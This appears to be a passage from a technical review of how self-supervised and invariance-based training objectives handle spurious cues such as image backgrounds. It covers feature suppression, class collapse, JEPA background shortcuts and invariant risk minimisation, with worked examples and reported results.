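They later repeated the measurement with features from SimSiam encoders that they had trained from random weights on each dataset. The table shows the error rates from both measurements. Guessing would give an error rate of about 50%.

| Dataset | CLIP: same cue, different class | CLIP: same class, different cue | SimSiam: same cue, different class | SimSiam: same class, different cue |
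|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 25.3% | 11.2% | 44.9% | 9.4% |
| CelebA | 10.4% | 3.7% | 18.9% | 15.7% |
| MetaShift | 16.3% | 13.6% | 28.6% | 21.4% |
| Colored MNIST | 31.6% | 8.3% | 37.3% | 3.2% |

In every dataset, the class was harder to recover than the cue, though the gap was small for MetaShift. This fits the assumption that s is larger than c. But these error rates aren't the probabilities in the example. A classifier may also confuse two groups because they look similar to begin with, as many bird species do. Hamidieh and colleagues don't report error rates for unaltered images, so we can't tell from the CLIP figures how much of the difference comes from the alterations.

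The SimSiam figures are more direct evidence of what the features stored after training. On Waterbirds, a classifier could identify the background from the features with 9.4% error, but it did little better than chance at identifying the type of bird. The error for colour on Colored MNIST was low because the researchers trained SimSiam without colour distortion, so both views kept the digit's colour.

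Some of this weakness comes from small datasets rather than the objective. With a head trained on balanced groups, the SimSiam encoder reached 48.3% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, while an encoder trained on labels reached only 41.1%. The contrast was clearer on MetaShift, where SimSiam reached 42.3% and the encoder trained on labels reached 83.5%. Balancing the groups during SimSiam training did not consistently improve accuracy, which is unsurprising if the views are partly responsible.

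### Objects that occur together

Two crops of the same photo of a dinner table may show different things, such as a fork and a plate of food, and training then pulls their embeddings together. In the terms of the four-group example, these crops share the scene but not the object.

Aubret, Triesch and Teulière (2026), in *Your Self-Supervised Projection Head Captures Object Co-Occurrence Statistics*, estimated how often two crops of the same image show different objects. They cropped ImageNet photographs to produce a million pairs of views and used a trained ResNet-50 to name the contents of each crop. One count included every pair with different names. A stricter count included only pairs in which each crop's name was missing from the network's top five predictions for the other. With standard settings, which allow crops as small as 8% of the image, they estimated that about 15% of pairs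 were inconsistent. The figure is uncertain because the network can misname a small crop even when both crops show the same object.

They next tested whether trained networks store which objects occur together. The researchers used a segmentation model to cut single objects out of their photographs, because the background can reveal the context, as a table does for a fork. For each network layer, they averaged the output over all the images in a category and measured how similar these averages were between categories. They also counted how often each pair of categories appeared together in ordinary scenes. They compared the two rankings of pairs with Kendall's tau, which is 100 on their scale if the rankings are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated.

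On a set of 736 objects in 53 categories, with scenes from the COCO photograph collection, DINO's encoder scored 9.0 and the best layer of its projection head scored 33.4. For BYOL, a method related to SimSiam, the scores were 3.5 and 22.3. The middle layers of the projection head usually did best, while its last layer often did poorly. The encoder was better at recognising the objects themselves. In a test that matched each object to another image of the same category, DINO's accuracy fell from 92.9% with the encoder's features to 86.0% by the end of the projection head.

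The projection head's advantage isn't uniform, however. On a much larger set of 118,068 objects in 1,002 categories, DINO scored 39.8 in the encoder and 43.3 in the head, while BYOL's encoder scored slightly higher than its head. Discarding the head therefore doesn't remove all information about which objects go together. Supervised features also contain this information. Those of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet labels scored 10.6 on the COCO set and 37.0 on the larger one, close to the self-supervised encoders.

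Aubret and colleagues argue that co-occurrence helps networks learn categories. Across pretrained networks, a higher co-occurrence score in the projection head correlated with better ImageNet accuracy. To test for a causal effect, they randomly assigned the 1,000 ImageNet classes to 300 artificial contexts, so boats and elephants might share one. They then trained SimCLR and DINO for 100 epochs. With a fixed probability, the second view in a pair came from an image of a different class in the same context. A probability of 0.3 worked best and improved accuracy by up to 5.52%. Accuracy fell at higher probabilities, and DINO collapsed at 0.7 and 0.9.

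This shows that a network can learn categories faster when some of its training pairs show different objects. But the researchers used ImageNet's labels to choose the pairs. Each context contained only three or four classes, so the pairing gave the network a lot of information about an image's class. Objects co-occur much less predictably in natural scenes, so the gain there could be smaller.

Co-occurrence, like a bird's habitat, can be a useful signal for one task and a spurious cue for another. Seeing forks and plates together helps to identify a dining room, and people's judgements of which objects are alike also partly follow co-occurrence. Across 101 network layers, those that better matched co-occurrence in COCO scenes also tended to better match human judgements, with a correlation of 0.52. But the association between forks and plates can mislead a head that has to decide whether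 a fork is present when the image shows a plate of food without one.

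## When does an easy cue crowd out a harder feature?

A new head can learn to ignore a cue, but it can't recover a feature that the encoder didn't store. When an encoder leaves out a feature because an easier one already satisfies the training objective, researchers call this feature suppression.

Definitions of feature suppression differ in how much information about the feature must be lost. Robinson, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?*, count a feature as suppressed only if changing it has no effect on the distribution of the encoder's outputs. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher Contrastive Learning to Mitigate Feature Suppression*, use a much weaker condition, that a linear probe can't recover the feature exactly. Suppose an encoder outputs the background w = ±1 and the product w·b, where b = ±1 is the type of bird and each combination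 is equally common. Multiplying the two outputs gives b, so the information is still there, but a linear probe for the bird does no better than guessing. Most of the experiments below use linear probes, so a low score may mean that a feature is present but hard to recover linearly.

### Digits, objects and random bits

Chen, Luo and Li (2020), in *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses*, ran the first systematic experiments on feature suppression. They overlaid a handwritten digit on each ImageNet photograph, repeated it in nine fixed positions, and then made the two views by cropping and recolouring. They also varied the number of different digit images in the training set. The more there were, the better a digit identified the photograph a view came from. As the number grew, SimCLR's features became better for recognising digits and much worse for recognising the objects in the photographs,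 while the accuracy of a network trained on ImageNet labels hardly changed.

They also placed two digits on a canvas 112 pixels wide and enlarged one of them. The table shows how well a linear classifier recognised the digit that stayed 20 pixels wide.

| Width of the larger digit | Trained on labels | SimCLR, τ = 0.05 | SimCLR, τ = 0.2 | Untrained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 pixels | 99.1% | 97.8% | 98.7% | 16.5% |
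| 50 pixels | 99.2% | 96.5% | 87.5% | 16.6% |
| 60 pixels | 99.1% | 88.5% | 24.9% | 16.6% |
| 80 pixels | 99.0% | 39.9% | 20.3% | 16.5% |

SimCLR recognised the larger digit with at least 97.7% accuracy throughout. It still reached 98.3% accuracy when trained on canvases with 16 digits of equal size that didn't overlap, so having several objects in an image was not the problem in itself.

In a third experiment, each image carried a random number in extra channels alongside red, green and blue, and both views of the image kept that number. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, a number of fewer than 15 bits was enough to make the encoder ignore the photograph completely. Batch size helps explain this, because the encoder only has to pick out a view's partner from one batch. With 5 bits there are 32 possible numbers, so about 32 images in a batch of 1,024 share each number, and the encoder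 needs another feature to tell them apart. With 15 bits there are 32,768 possible numbers, and an image shares its number with another in the batch only about 3% of the time.

Each extra bit doubles the batch size needed, so larger batches are not a practical solution. Chen and colleagues estimate that 30 bits would require more than a billion images per batch. BYOL also showed suppression in preliminary tests, although it doesn't compare different images. The random bits did much less damage to a variational autoencoder, which learns by reconstructing its input.

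### Equal losses, different features

A low contrastive loss doesn't guarantee that the encoder has learned every useful feature. Robinson and colleagues proved this for the InfoNCE loss with an unlimited number of comparison images. Their encoder maps images to points on a sphere, and the loss is lowest when two views of the same image map to the same point and the images cover the sphere evenly. Suppose either of two independent features could spread the images evenly on its own. An encoder can then reach the lowest possible loss by storing either one and ignoring the other. Many real features take only a few values and can't cover a sphere, so the proof shows that an encoder can miss a useful feature, but not how often this happens.

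The researchers trained 33 SimCLR encoders on Hermann and Lampinen's images of coloured, textured shapes, without colour distortion, so both views of an image kept its colour. Encoders with a lower loss were better at colour but worse at shape and texture. Among seven encoders trained on photographs overlaid with digits, those with a lower loss recognised digits better and objects worse. However, the encoders had different training settings, and the researchers computed every loss at a temperature of 0.5. Part of the correlation may therefore reflect which encoders had trained at or near that temperature.

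These settings controlled how hard it was to tell images apart. Lowering the temperature gives more weight to the comparison images that most resemble the target, and sampling "hard negatives" makes such images more common. Both changes improved the encoding of shape and texture but worsened the encoding of colour. If all the images in a comparison have the same colour, colour doesn't help to find the right partner. Robinson and colleagues proved, under the same assumptions as before, that the best encoder for such comparisons discards the shared feature.

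Their remedy, implicit feature modification, is meant to avoid this trade-off. It subtracts ε from the right partner's similarity and adds ε to every other image's, then averages the resulting loss with the ordinary one. With ε = 0.1 and τ = 0.2, this lowers the odds of picking the right partner by a factor of e^(2ε/τ), or about 2.7. A cue that was enough to identify the partner may no longer be enough, so adding other features lowers the loss further. The method improved probe accuracy for colour, shape and texture at all three temperatures tested. The gain was smaller on ordinary photographs, where accuracy on 100 ImageNet classes rose from 80.4% to 81.1%.

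### Which features does training drop?

Xue, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?*, worked out which features disappear in a simple model. Each example is a sum of features and noise:

x = y·φ₁v₁ + t·φ₂v₂ + ρ·φₖvₖ + noise

Each v is a direction in the input, at right angles to the others, and each φ is the strength of a feature. The class y, the subclass t and the irrelevant value ρ are each +1 or −1, equally often. In the paper's illustration, y distinguishes dogs from cats, t distinguishes fluffy animals from the rest, and ρ distinguishes backgrounds such as grass and forest. Each example has only one of the K − 2 irrelevant features. The two views keep all the features and differ only in their noise.

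Xue and colleagues study a linear encoder, f(x) = Wx + b, with p outputs and the spectral contrastive loss. Many choices of W and b minimize this loss. They analyze the minimum-norm solution, which has the smallest sum of squared weights, because gradient training tends to favour simple solutions. This solution can lose the class feature if the encoder has too few outputs, or if the alterations preserve irrelevant features better than relevant ones.

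The first constraint is the number of outputs, which limits how many features the encoder can store. Since both views keep every feature, storing any one of them lowers the loss by the same amount, unlike in the four-group example. The best scale for a stored feature is a variance of 1 across the images, so a feature whose variance in the input is 0.5 needs a squared weight of 1/0.5 = 2. Weaker features need larger weights, so the minimum-norm encoder leaves them out when it has too few outputs to store every feature.

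Suppose half the photographs were taken outdoors, on grass or in a forest, and half indoors, on carpet or tiles. An irrelevant feature that appears in only half the images has half the variance it would have if it appeared in all of them. If we ignore noise, the losses might be as follows.

| Feature | Strength φ | Variance | Squared weight needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant (same for every image) | – | 1.00 | 1.00 |
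| Fluffy or not (subclass) | 0.9 | 0.81 | 1.23 |
| Grass or forest | 1.2 | 0.72 | 1.39 |
| Carpet or tiles | 1.0 | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| Dog or cat (class) | 0.6 | 0.36 | 2.78 |

An encoder with four outputs can store any four of these five features and reach the same minimum loss, −4. Leaving out the class gives a total squared weight of 5.62, while leaving out carpet or tiles instead gives 6.40. The minimum-norm encoder therefore leaves out the class and can't distinguish dogs from cats. With a fifth output, it could store all five features. With four, it would keep the class only if the strength of the carpet-or-tiles feature fell below about 0.85, the point where the two features have equal variance.

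Giving the encoder more outputs doesn't always help. Suppose there are so many irrelevant features that almost every training image has a different one, and the alterations leave these features intact but slightly disturb the class and subclass. The irrelevant feature then identifies each image perfectly, while using the class would make the embeddings of an image's two views differ. Xue and colleagues proved that in this case the minimum-norm encoder gives the class no weight, however many outputs it has.

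The theorems describe the minimum-norm solution but don't prove that gradient descent finds it. In simulations of the case with too few outputs, gradient descent lost the class feature once an irrelevant feature's variance exceeded the class feature's, as predicted.

### Class collapse

Training with labels can keep an easy cue from crowding out the features that identify a class, but it can also lose distinctions within the class. Supervised contrastive learning treats any two images of the same class as a positive pair, so the loss is lowest when every training image of a class has the same embedding. If the labels are only "dog" and "cat", this loss does not reward keeping fluffy dogs apart from other dogs. Researchers call this merging of subclasses class collapse. It is a problem if a later task depends on one of the lost distinctions.

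Xue and colleagues proved that some encoders with the lowest possible loss collapse the subclasses of training images but still separate those of new images. The minimum-norm encoder doesn't separate them in new images either. They also proved that gradient descent can learn the subclass feature early in training if the feature's average value is far enough from zero. In that case, the average image of each class includes some of the subclass feature, and one part of the gradient pulls the weights towards that average. Another part counteracts this as the weights grow. In a simulation, the encoder began to lose the subclass feature at about the time the two parts became equal in size, but the researchers haven't proved that this must happen.

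A deep network behaved similarly. Xue and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, whose 100 classes form 20 broad categories, using only the broad labels. Accuracy on the 100 classes rose for about 200 epochs and then fell, but accuracy on the broad categories did not fall.

Adding the supervised and unsupervised losses together can prevent both failures. In the example with four outputs, training on the supervised loss alone would store only the constant and the class. If each loss has half the weight, storing the constant or the class lowers the total by 1, while storing any other feature lowers it by only 0.25. The class is therefore stored even though it needs large weights. The two remaining outputs store the other features that need the smallest weights, which are fluffiness and whether the background is grass or forest. The subclass still has to be reasonably strong, because the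 combined loss would drop fluffiness if it had a lower variance than both kinds of background.

Xue and colleagues tested a combined loss on CIFAR-100 with a random bit added to each image. The supervised part had 80% of the weight.

| Loss | Accuracy on 100 classes | Accuracy on broad categories |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 28.1% | 61.1% |
| Unsupervised | 34.1% | 52.3% |
| Combined | 35.7% | 63.9% |

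The right mixture of supervised and unsupervised loss depends on the temperature, τ. In *A Theoretical Framework for Preventing Class Collapse in Supervised Contrastive Learning*, Lee, Oh and colleagues (2025) analyse the usual softmax loss because the spectral version is rare in practice. They prove that, with enough dimensions, every optimal solution lies on a path between complete collapse and equal distances between all images. Substituting this path into the loss gives the weight the unsupervised part needs to prevent collapse. With ten classes, many images per class and one view per image, the classes stay collapsed until that weight exceeds about 55% at τ = 0.5, 4% at τ = 0.2, and less than 0.1% at τ = 0.1.

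But a higher temperature can work better. *Breaking the Geometric Bottleneck* (2026) reports distillation experiments with DINOv2 and CIFAR-100 that used a supervised contrastive loss. Raising the temperature from 0.05 to 1.0 increased probe accuracy from 24.0% to 33.9% and the features' effective rank, a measure of how many dimensions they use, from 16.2 to 31.8. This doesn't contradict Robinson and colleagues, who used a loss without labels and measured competition between features.

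### Does the linear theory apply to deep networks?

Xue and colleagues tested the prediction about embedding size on CIFAR-10 with two random bits added to each image. Their narrowest ResNet-18 had an embedding of 32 numbers and reached 34.4% accuracy on the ten classes. Widening every layer until the embedding had 512 numbers raised this to 72.0%. When they widened only the last block to reach the same embedding size, accuracy was 58.1%. The last block therefore accounts for about 24 of the 38 percentage points gained, and the rest came from the earlier layers. Larger networks are often more accurate anyway, so reduced suppression may not explain the whole improvement. (The paper's appendix describes the 34.4% as accuracy at telling animals from vehicles, but that would be worse than guessing.)

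A larger embedding also reduced suppression on handwritten digits with a few random bits, but not with 15. This fits the theorem about nearly unique irrelevant features.

Later work found similar competition in other settings. *Learning the Unlearned* (2024) trained SimCLR and MoCo-v2, another contrastive method, on small photographs overlaid with digits, and both encoded the digits better than the objects in the photographs. *Whence the Voice?* (2026) analyses a model that locates two sound sources in an image. The source whose sound and image match more strongly at the start dominates training, and the gradient for the weaker one fades.

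The number of useful dimensions may also depend on what the two views share. *Multi-modal contrastive learning adapts to intrinsic dimensions of shared latent variables* (2025) studied paired data of different kinds and found that the learned features adapt to the number of independent factors the two kinds share. When the temperature was learned during training, it moved towards zero at every output size tested. These experiments did not include an easy cue competing with a harder feature, so they don't show whether a learned temperature prevents suppression.

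Wu and colleagues tested a different loss, which rewards directions in which different images vary a lot but two views of the same image vary little. It outperformed the self-supervised baselines both on simulated data designed to cause suppression and in diagnosing acute promyelocytic leukaemia from images of blood cells. But the final clinical test had only 24 patients, so a single diagnosis changes accuracy by about four percentage points. The researchers had also fine-tuned the encoder on labelled patients, so the clinical result doesn't show which features it had learned during pretraining.

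## Do reconstruction and prediction objectives keep different cues?

An encoder can also learn without labels by filling in missing parts of an image. A masked autoencoder hides some patches of the image, encodes the rest, and uses a second network, the decoder, to rebuild the hidden pixels. Joint-embedding prediction also hides part of the input, but predicts the features of that part instead of its pixels. In video, it can predict the features of later frames. Both objectives can lead the encoder to keep information about the background, but for different reasons.

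A masked autoencoder's loss is usually the average squared error over the hidden pixels, whatever they show. If a bird covers 10% of a photo and training hides patches at random, about 90% of the hidden pixels show background, so the background usually affects the loss much more than the bird does.

In joint-embedding prediction, the encoder produces both the input to the prediction and its target. Training can therefore lower the loss by dropping details that are hard to predict, such as the exact position of leaves, which a masked autoencoder would have to rebuild. Like methods that train two views to agree, it needs some protection against collapse. It tends to keep properties that differ between images but are predictable within each one, and many backgrounds fit that description.

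### Variance and stability

*Joint-Embedding vs Reconstruction* (Van Assel, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) works out which features each objective keeps when the networks are linear. Its reconstruction model rebuilds an original image from an altered copy. Its joint-embedding model minimizes the squared distance between the features of two altered copies, while requiring the encoder's outputs to be uncorrelated and have equal variance. This second model has no separate predictor, so it is a simplified version of both agreement between views and joint-embedding prediction.

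Suppose the features are independent, v is a feature's variance across images, and t is the variance that the alterations add to it. The solutions then reduce to one score per feature, and an encoder with k outputs stores the k features with the highest scores:

- Reconstruction: v²/(v + t)
- Joint embedding: v/(v + t)

The reconstruction score is how much storing the feature lowers the loss. The joint-embedding score is the share of the feature's variance that doesn't come from the alterations. The reconstruction score equals the joint-embedding score times v, so only reconstruction favours a feature for varying a lot. Without alterations, the reconstruction score ranks features purely by variance. This fits the link Esser and colleagues describe between linear autoencoders and principal component analysis, a standard method for finding the directions in which data vary most.

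Suppose images have three independent features: camera noise, background and object shape. The alterations add noise with the same variance as the camera noise but leave the background and shape unchanged.

| Feature | v | t | Reconstruction score | Joint-embedding score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera noise | 9 | 9 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| Background | 4 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Object shape | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Reconstruction with one output stores the camera noise, and with two it stores the noise and the background. Joint embedding drops the noise. With two outputs, it stores the background and the shape at equal scale. With one, storing the background, the shape, or a mixture of them gives the same loss, so the objective does not favor removing the background.

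With a two-output encoder, stronger alterations can also make reconstruction drop the noise, but only if t is above 72. Reconstruction would rank shape above the background only if the alterations added a variance of more than 12 to the background. For joint embedding, any added background variance would be enough, provided the shape stayed unchanged. But if the alterations disturbed the shape even slightly and left the background alone, joint embedding would rank the background first.

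Van Assel and colleagues derive a general condition for choosing between the objectives. Let δ be the lowest joint-embedding score among the features that matter, and η² the lowest reconstruction score among them. If every irrelevant feature has a variance above η²/δ, joint embedding can remove those features with less effect from the alterations than reconstruction requires. The reverse holds if every irrelevant feature has a variance below η²/δ. When only one feature matters, η²/δ is its variance. In the example, if the camera noise had a variance of 0.25 and the alterations didn't affect it, reconstruction with two outputs would drop it, while joint embedding would give it the same score as the shape.

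On this basis, Van Assel and colleagues recommend joint embedding when irrelevant features are strong, citing image backgrounds as a typical case. That advice depends on having alterations that change the background. They also prove that supervised learning ignores irrelevant features if it has enough labelled data, whatever the alterations. However, the proof assumes that irrelevant features are independent of the labels, so it doesn't cover a background that helps predict the label.

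### Comparing trained networks

Van Assel and colleagues also tested deep networks on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, using pixelation, random noise and zoom blur at increasing severity. Between the mildest and most severe levels, linear-probe accuracy fell by an average of 25.1% of its starting value for a masked autoencoder, 10.5% for DINO and 12.4% for BYOL. This agrees with the theory, but the networks differed in more than their objectives. BYOL used a ResNet, while the other two used vision transformers. DINO and BYOL also train on cropped, recoloured and blurred images, while a masked autoencoder mainly hides patches. According to the theory, these different alterations could also change which features survive. The corruptions were also unrelated to the image's class, so the experiment measured robustness to noise, not reliance on a spurious cue.

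In *How Robust is Unsupervised Representation Learning to Distribution Shift?*, Shi, Torr and colleagues (2022) made a more controlled comparison. They trained four kinds of autoencoder, three self-supervised methods (SimCLR, SimSiam and BYOL) and a supervised network, all with the same augmentations and, within each dataset, the same type of encoder. They then froze the encoders and trained new heads on a small sample from the test setting, where the training correlation was absent.

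One of their two synthetic datasets paired handwritten digits with photographs of cars or planes, much like the images of Shah and colleagues, and the other showed coloured shapes. Their two real datasets were tissue scans from several hospitals, used to find breast cancer, and satellite images from different parts of the world, used to identify buildings and land use. For the real datasets, the researchers also selected training images so that the hospital or region matched the label as closely as possible. The table shows the average accuracy for each family of methods, with worst-group accuracy for the satellite images.

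| Task and training data | Autoencoders | Self-supervised | Supervised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car or plane, digit always matches | 79.9% | 86.1% | 51.5% |
| Shape, colour always matches | 52.5% | 82.7% | 44.0% |
| Cancer, original data | 86.9% | 89.8% | 86.8% |
| Cancer, strongest correlation with hospital | 83.1% | 80.9% | 73.4% |
| Satellite images, original data | 22.8% | 29.6% | 35.6% |
| Satellite images, strongest correlation with region | 18.3% | 26.9% | 25.7% |

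The first row shows the clearest difference between the objectives. The digit was enough to predict the label, so supervised training didn't require the encoder to represent the vehicle. An autoencoder had to encode something about the vehicle to rebuild the image. But when Shi and colleagues trained the heads on the original biased data, accuracy on vehicles was about 51% for all three families, no better than guessing. The unsupervised encoders had stored information about the vehicle, but their heads still used the digit.

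Autoencoders did much worse on shapes. Their accuracy was also around 50% when colour and shape were unrelated in the training data, so the correlation can't be the main reason. Shi and colleagues suggest that autoencoders did poorly on satellite images because they use capacity on fine detail, which would be consistent with the linear theory.

The results on real images are less clear. When cancer and hospital were most strongly correlated, SimCLR scored 85.8% and BYOL 74.8%, a larger gap than between the self-supervised and supervised averages. The supervised score also had a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points across runs. Using the same augmentations for every method removes one difference between them, but the comparison still isn't neutral, because these augmentations were designed for self-supervised learning and might suit autoencoders less well.

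Comparisons between downloaded encoders are even harder to interpret because their training images, architectures, sizes and augmentations often differ along with their objectives. If one encoder stores less about backgrounds than another, any of these differences could be the reason. To isolate the effect of the objective, researchers have to train the encoders themselves and vary one thing at a time.

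### Fixed backgrounds in video

Sobal and colleagues (2022), in *Joint Embedding Predictive Architectures Focus on Slow Features*, compared feature prediction with pixel prediction on short videos of a moving dot. The network received the first frame and a record of how the dot moved at each step, then predicted either the features of later frames or their pixels. Each method used the same encoder and predictor architectures, the same videos and no augmentations. The researchers then trained a linear probe to recover the dot's position. They added a distracting background of random noise or small photographs, which either changed with every frame or stayed fixed within each video but differed between videos.

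In experiments by Sobal and colleagues, all the methods worked well when the background noise changed every frame. When the noise was fixed, joint-embedding prediction failed with both its SimCLR-based and VICReg-based losses, while reconstruction continued to work well unless the background was very bright. Every method was tuned separately for each type and level of noise, so poor settings probably don't explain the failure. Without this tuning, reconstruction did much worse when the noise was strong and changed every frame, while joint-embedding prediction was barely affected.

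The researchers also showed how an encoder can reach a VICReg loss of zero without storing the dot. It can copy some of the background noise into its features. These features are the same in every frame of a video, so the predictor only has to repeat its input to get a prediction error of zero. They also vary between videos and are uncorrelated, which satisfies the terms that prevent collapse. Reconstruction has no equivalent solution, because leaving out the dot would produce the wrong pixels.

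The background in this experiment is irrelevant and doesn't predict the dot's position. If a background did correlate with a later task's labels, as in Waterbirds, an encoder trained this way would pass the background cue to the head but not the feature needed to override it.

Gulati and Nemenman (2026), in *Contrast encodes inductive bias*, reproduced the failure and also found it in real videos of a swinging pendulum with added noise. Their two methods used contrastive losses that compared each prediction with frames from other videos, so a fixed noise pattern was enough to identify the right video. When they compared each prediction with other frames from the same video, the noise no longer helped, and probes recovered the position of the dot or pendulum about as well as supervised networks did.

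This change requires each video to show a wide range of the system's possible states. The hardest remaining case was noise that changed over roughly the length of a video. The new comparison also does not train the encoder to store anything that stays constant within a video, including a background that a later task might need.

### An even spread of features

*LeJEPA* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2025) proposed a simpler protection against collapse for joint-embedding prediction. Its loss has two parts. The first is the average squared distance between each view's embedding and the mean embedding of all views of the same image. The second, SIGReg, projects the embeddings onto many random directions and penalizes any projection that doesn't follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. If every possible projection follows this distribution, the embeddings have an isotropic Gaussian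 distribution, with equal variance in every direction and no correlation between dimensions.

Their argument for this target assumes that the encoder's future tasks are unknown. A linear probe with a penalty on large weights is biased towards features with high variance, so for any uneven spread of variance across features, there is some task on which the probe does worse than it would with an even spread. *Why Self-Supervised Encoders Want to Be Normal* (Domb, 2026) supports the same target with an information-theoretic argument, in which an isotropic Gaussian approximates the distribution that requires the fewest assumptions about the task.

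If the features were spread evenly, a spurious cue would lose one advantage, the larger scale that the background had in the four-group example. But the features would still encode the background, and a head trained on images where background and bird always matched would still use it.

In practice, SIGReg doesn't guarantee an even spread either. Das and Chaudhari (2026), in *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*, searched for batches of 256 embeddings that used only 32 of 64 dimensions but had a low penalty. The statistical test behind SIGReg accepted 90% of them as isotropic. More random directions didn't help, though larger batches did. Throughout training, LeJEPA's embeddings also had far fewer effective dimensions than were available. SIGReg therefore can't ensure that an encoder uses its spare dimensions for a harder feature.

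Das and Chaudhari also question the target, because the worst-case argument covers every possible task, while real tasks have structure and may benefit from uneven features. Their replacement for SIGReg controls the lengths of embeddings and the angles between them without requiring lengths and angles to be independent. It improved final ImageNet accuracy by 1.8 percentage points, but higher accuracy on ordinary images doesn't imply less reliance on spurious cues.

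Even a perfect Gaussian spread wouldn't solve the problem with fixed backgrounds. Zhang, Terver and colleagues (2026) proved this in *H-JEPA* for any penalty that depends only on the overall distribution of individual embeddings, including SIGReg. Their proof assumes infinitely many backgrounds, one per video. An encoder can then give each background its own embedding so that the embeddings together form a perfect Gaussian. All frames of a video share one embedding, so the prediction error is zero. This solution has the lowest possible loss, but the proof doesn't show that training will find it. Other encoders can also reach zero prediction error, for example by storing a robot arm's position when its movements follow exactly from its recorded actions.

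Training did lead to the background solution on DROID, a collection of real robot videos in which the scene, lighting and objects change between recordings. In all 15 runs that relied on SIGReg alone, the predictor came to ignore the robot's actions almost completely. In the runs that trained past 50 epochs, less than 2% of the variance in the embeddings came from changes within a recording. At the strongest SIGReg setting tested, the score for the model's planned arm movements peaked at about 8% and fell to −81% by the end of training, on a scale where 0% means not moving and 100% means matching an expert's path.

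To prevent this, Zhang and colleagues added an inverse-dynamics loss, which trains the network to work out the robot's action from the embeddings of two consecutive frames. The network cannot do this if both embeddings contain only the background. The score rose to 31%.

The inverse dynamics loss needs a record of the actions, so it can't be used to train an encoder on ordinary photographs. It can also make the encoder capture the moving object at the expense of stationary ones. In an experiment by Sobal and colleagues with three dots, a joint-embedding model located the stationary dot with an error of 0.066 and the dot controlled by the actions with an error of 0.277, where guessing would give 0.235. With inverse dynamics, the error was 0.035 for the controlled dot and 0.272 for the stationary one.

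## Does requiring one classifier to work in every environment remove the cue?

Training two views to agree can't remove a background that both views show. Invariance can also be required across whole datasets. Suppose researchers photograph birds in two countries, and the background matches the bird in 90% of the photos from one country and 80% from the other. Each country's labelled photos form one environment. The best way to predict the label from the background differs between the two countries, but the best way to predict it from the bird's shape is the same in both. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) turned this difference into a training objective.

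Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) looks for an encoder Φ and a head w that

minimize Σₑ Rᵉ(w∘Φ), such that w is the best head on Φ in every environment e.

Rᵉ is the average loss in environment e, and w∘Φ means applying the encoder and then the head. Without the constraint, this would be ordinary training (ERM) on all the environments. The constraint requires that no other head on the same features has a lower loss in any one environment. For the usual losses, the average label of images with the same features must therefore be the same in every environment. The constraint doesn't require the features to be equally common in every environment, or any two images to share the same features.

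### Colored MNIST

Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRM on two-class Colored MNIST. A random quarter of the labels are wrong, so a digit's shape predicts its label only 75% of the time. The colour matches the label in 80% of images in one training environment, 90% in the other, and 10% in the test environment. Pezeshki and colleagues later used the same percentages.

Across the two training environments combined, colour matches the label 85% of the time and shape matches it 75% of the time. When they indicate different classes, the odds that colour is right are (0.85/0.15) / (0.75/0.25), or about 1.9 to 1. The best classifier for the combined data therefore follows colour on every image, and is right on 85% of the training images and 10% of the test images.

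IRM should reject this classifier. The table shows how likely a prediction is to be right, depending on what the features store.

| Features | Prediction | First environment | Second environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape only | Follow shape | 75% | 75% |
| Colour only | Follow colour | 80% | 90% |
| Both, when they agree | Follow both | 92.3% | 96.4% |
| Both, when they disagree | Follow colour | 57.1% | 75.0% |

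A head has the lowest loss when its predicted probabilities equal these percentages. If the features include colour, the best head differs between the environments, which violates the constraint. Features that store only shape satisfy it. Features that are identical for every image also satisfy it, but they have a higher loss.

| Training method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
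| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on grey digits | 73.5% | 73.0% |

IRM came within about six points of the accuracy of a network given no colour information. ERM's training accuracy is slightly above 85%, probably because the network memorized some of the flipped labels.

### The penalty used in practice

Enforcing the constraint exactly would require finding the best head for every environment each time the encoder changed. Arjovsky and colleagues instead trained their networks with a simpler objective, IRMv1:

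Σₑ [ Rᵉ(Φ) + λ·(dRᵉ(w·Φ)/dw at w = 1)² ]

Here Φ is the entire network, including its last layer, and w is a single number that multiplies its output. The first term is the ordinary loss. The derivative in the second term measures how fast the loss in environment e would change if w scaled all the scores slightly up or down. It is zero when no small rescaling would reduce the loss. The weight λ sets the strength of the penalty, and λ = 0 gives ERM.

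With the squared loss ½(score − y)² and labels y = ±1, the best colour-only classifier for the combined data outputs ±0.7. The best outputs would be ±0.6 in the first environment and ±0.8 in the second, so the derivatives are 0.07 and −0.07 and the total penalty is 0.0098λ. The best shape-only classifier outputs ±0.5 and has no penalty. Its losses in the two environments add up to 0.75, compared with 0.51 for the colour classifier, so its loss plus penalty is lower only if λ is above about 24, and a weaker penalty would leave the network relying on colour.

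### Too few environments

Arjovsky and colleagues proved that, for linear models, an invariance found across enough training environments also holds in new ones, provided the training environments differ sufficiently. The number of environments the proof requires grows with the number of input dimensions, although two were often enough in their experiments.

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, found how many environments IRM needs in a similar model. Each image has some core features and d spurious ones, all following normal distributions whose means change sign with the label. The core features behave the same way in every environment, while the means and variances of the spurious ones can vary. The network receives a linear mixture of all the features and is trained on unlimited data. Then the best solution to the IRM problem ignores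 the spurious features if and only if there are more than d environments.

Suppose, for example, that the spurious features are background and lighting, each with a variance of 1. For waterbirds, their means are 3 and 1 in the first environment and 1 and 3 in the second, and the means for landbirds are the negatives of these. Each feature is more reliable in one environment than in the other, but their sum has a mean of 4 for waterbirds in both. The same head on the sum is therefore best in both environments, so the sum satisfies the constraint. Adding a third environment with means of 2 and 1 would rule out the sum and every other useful combination of the two features.

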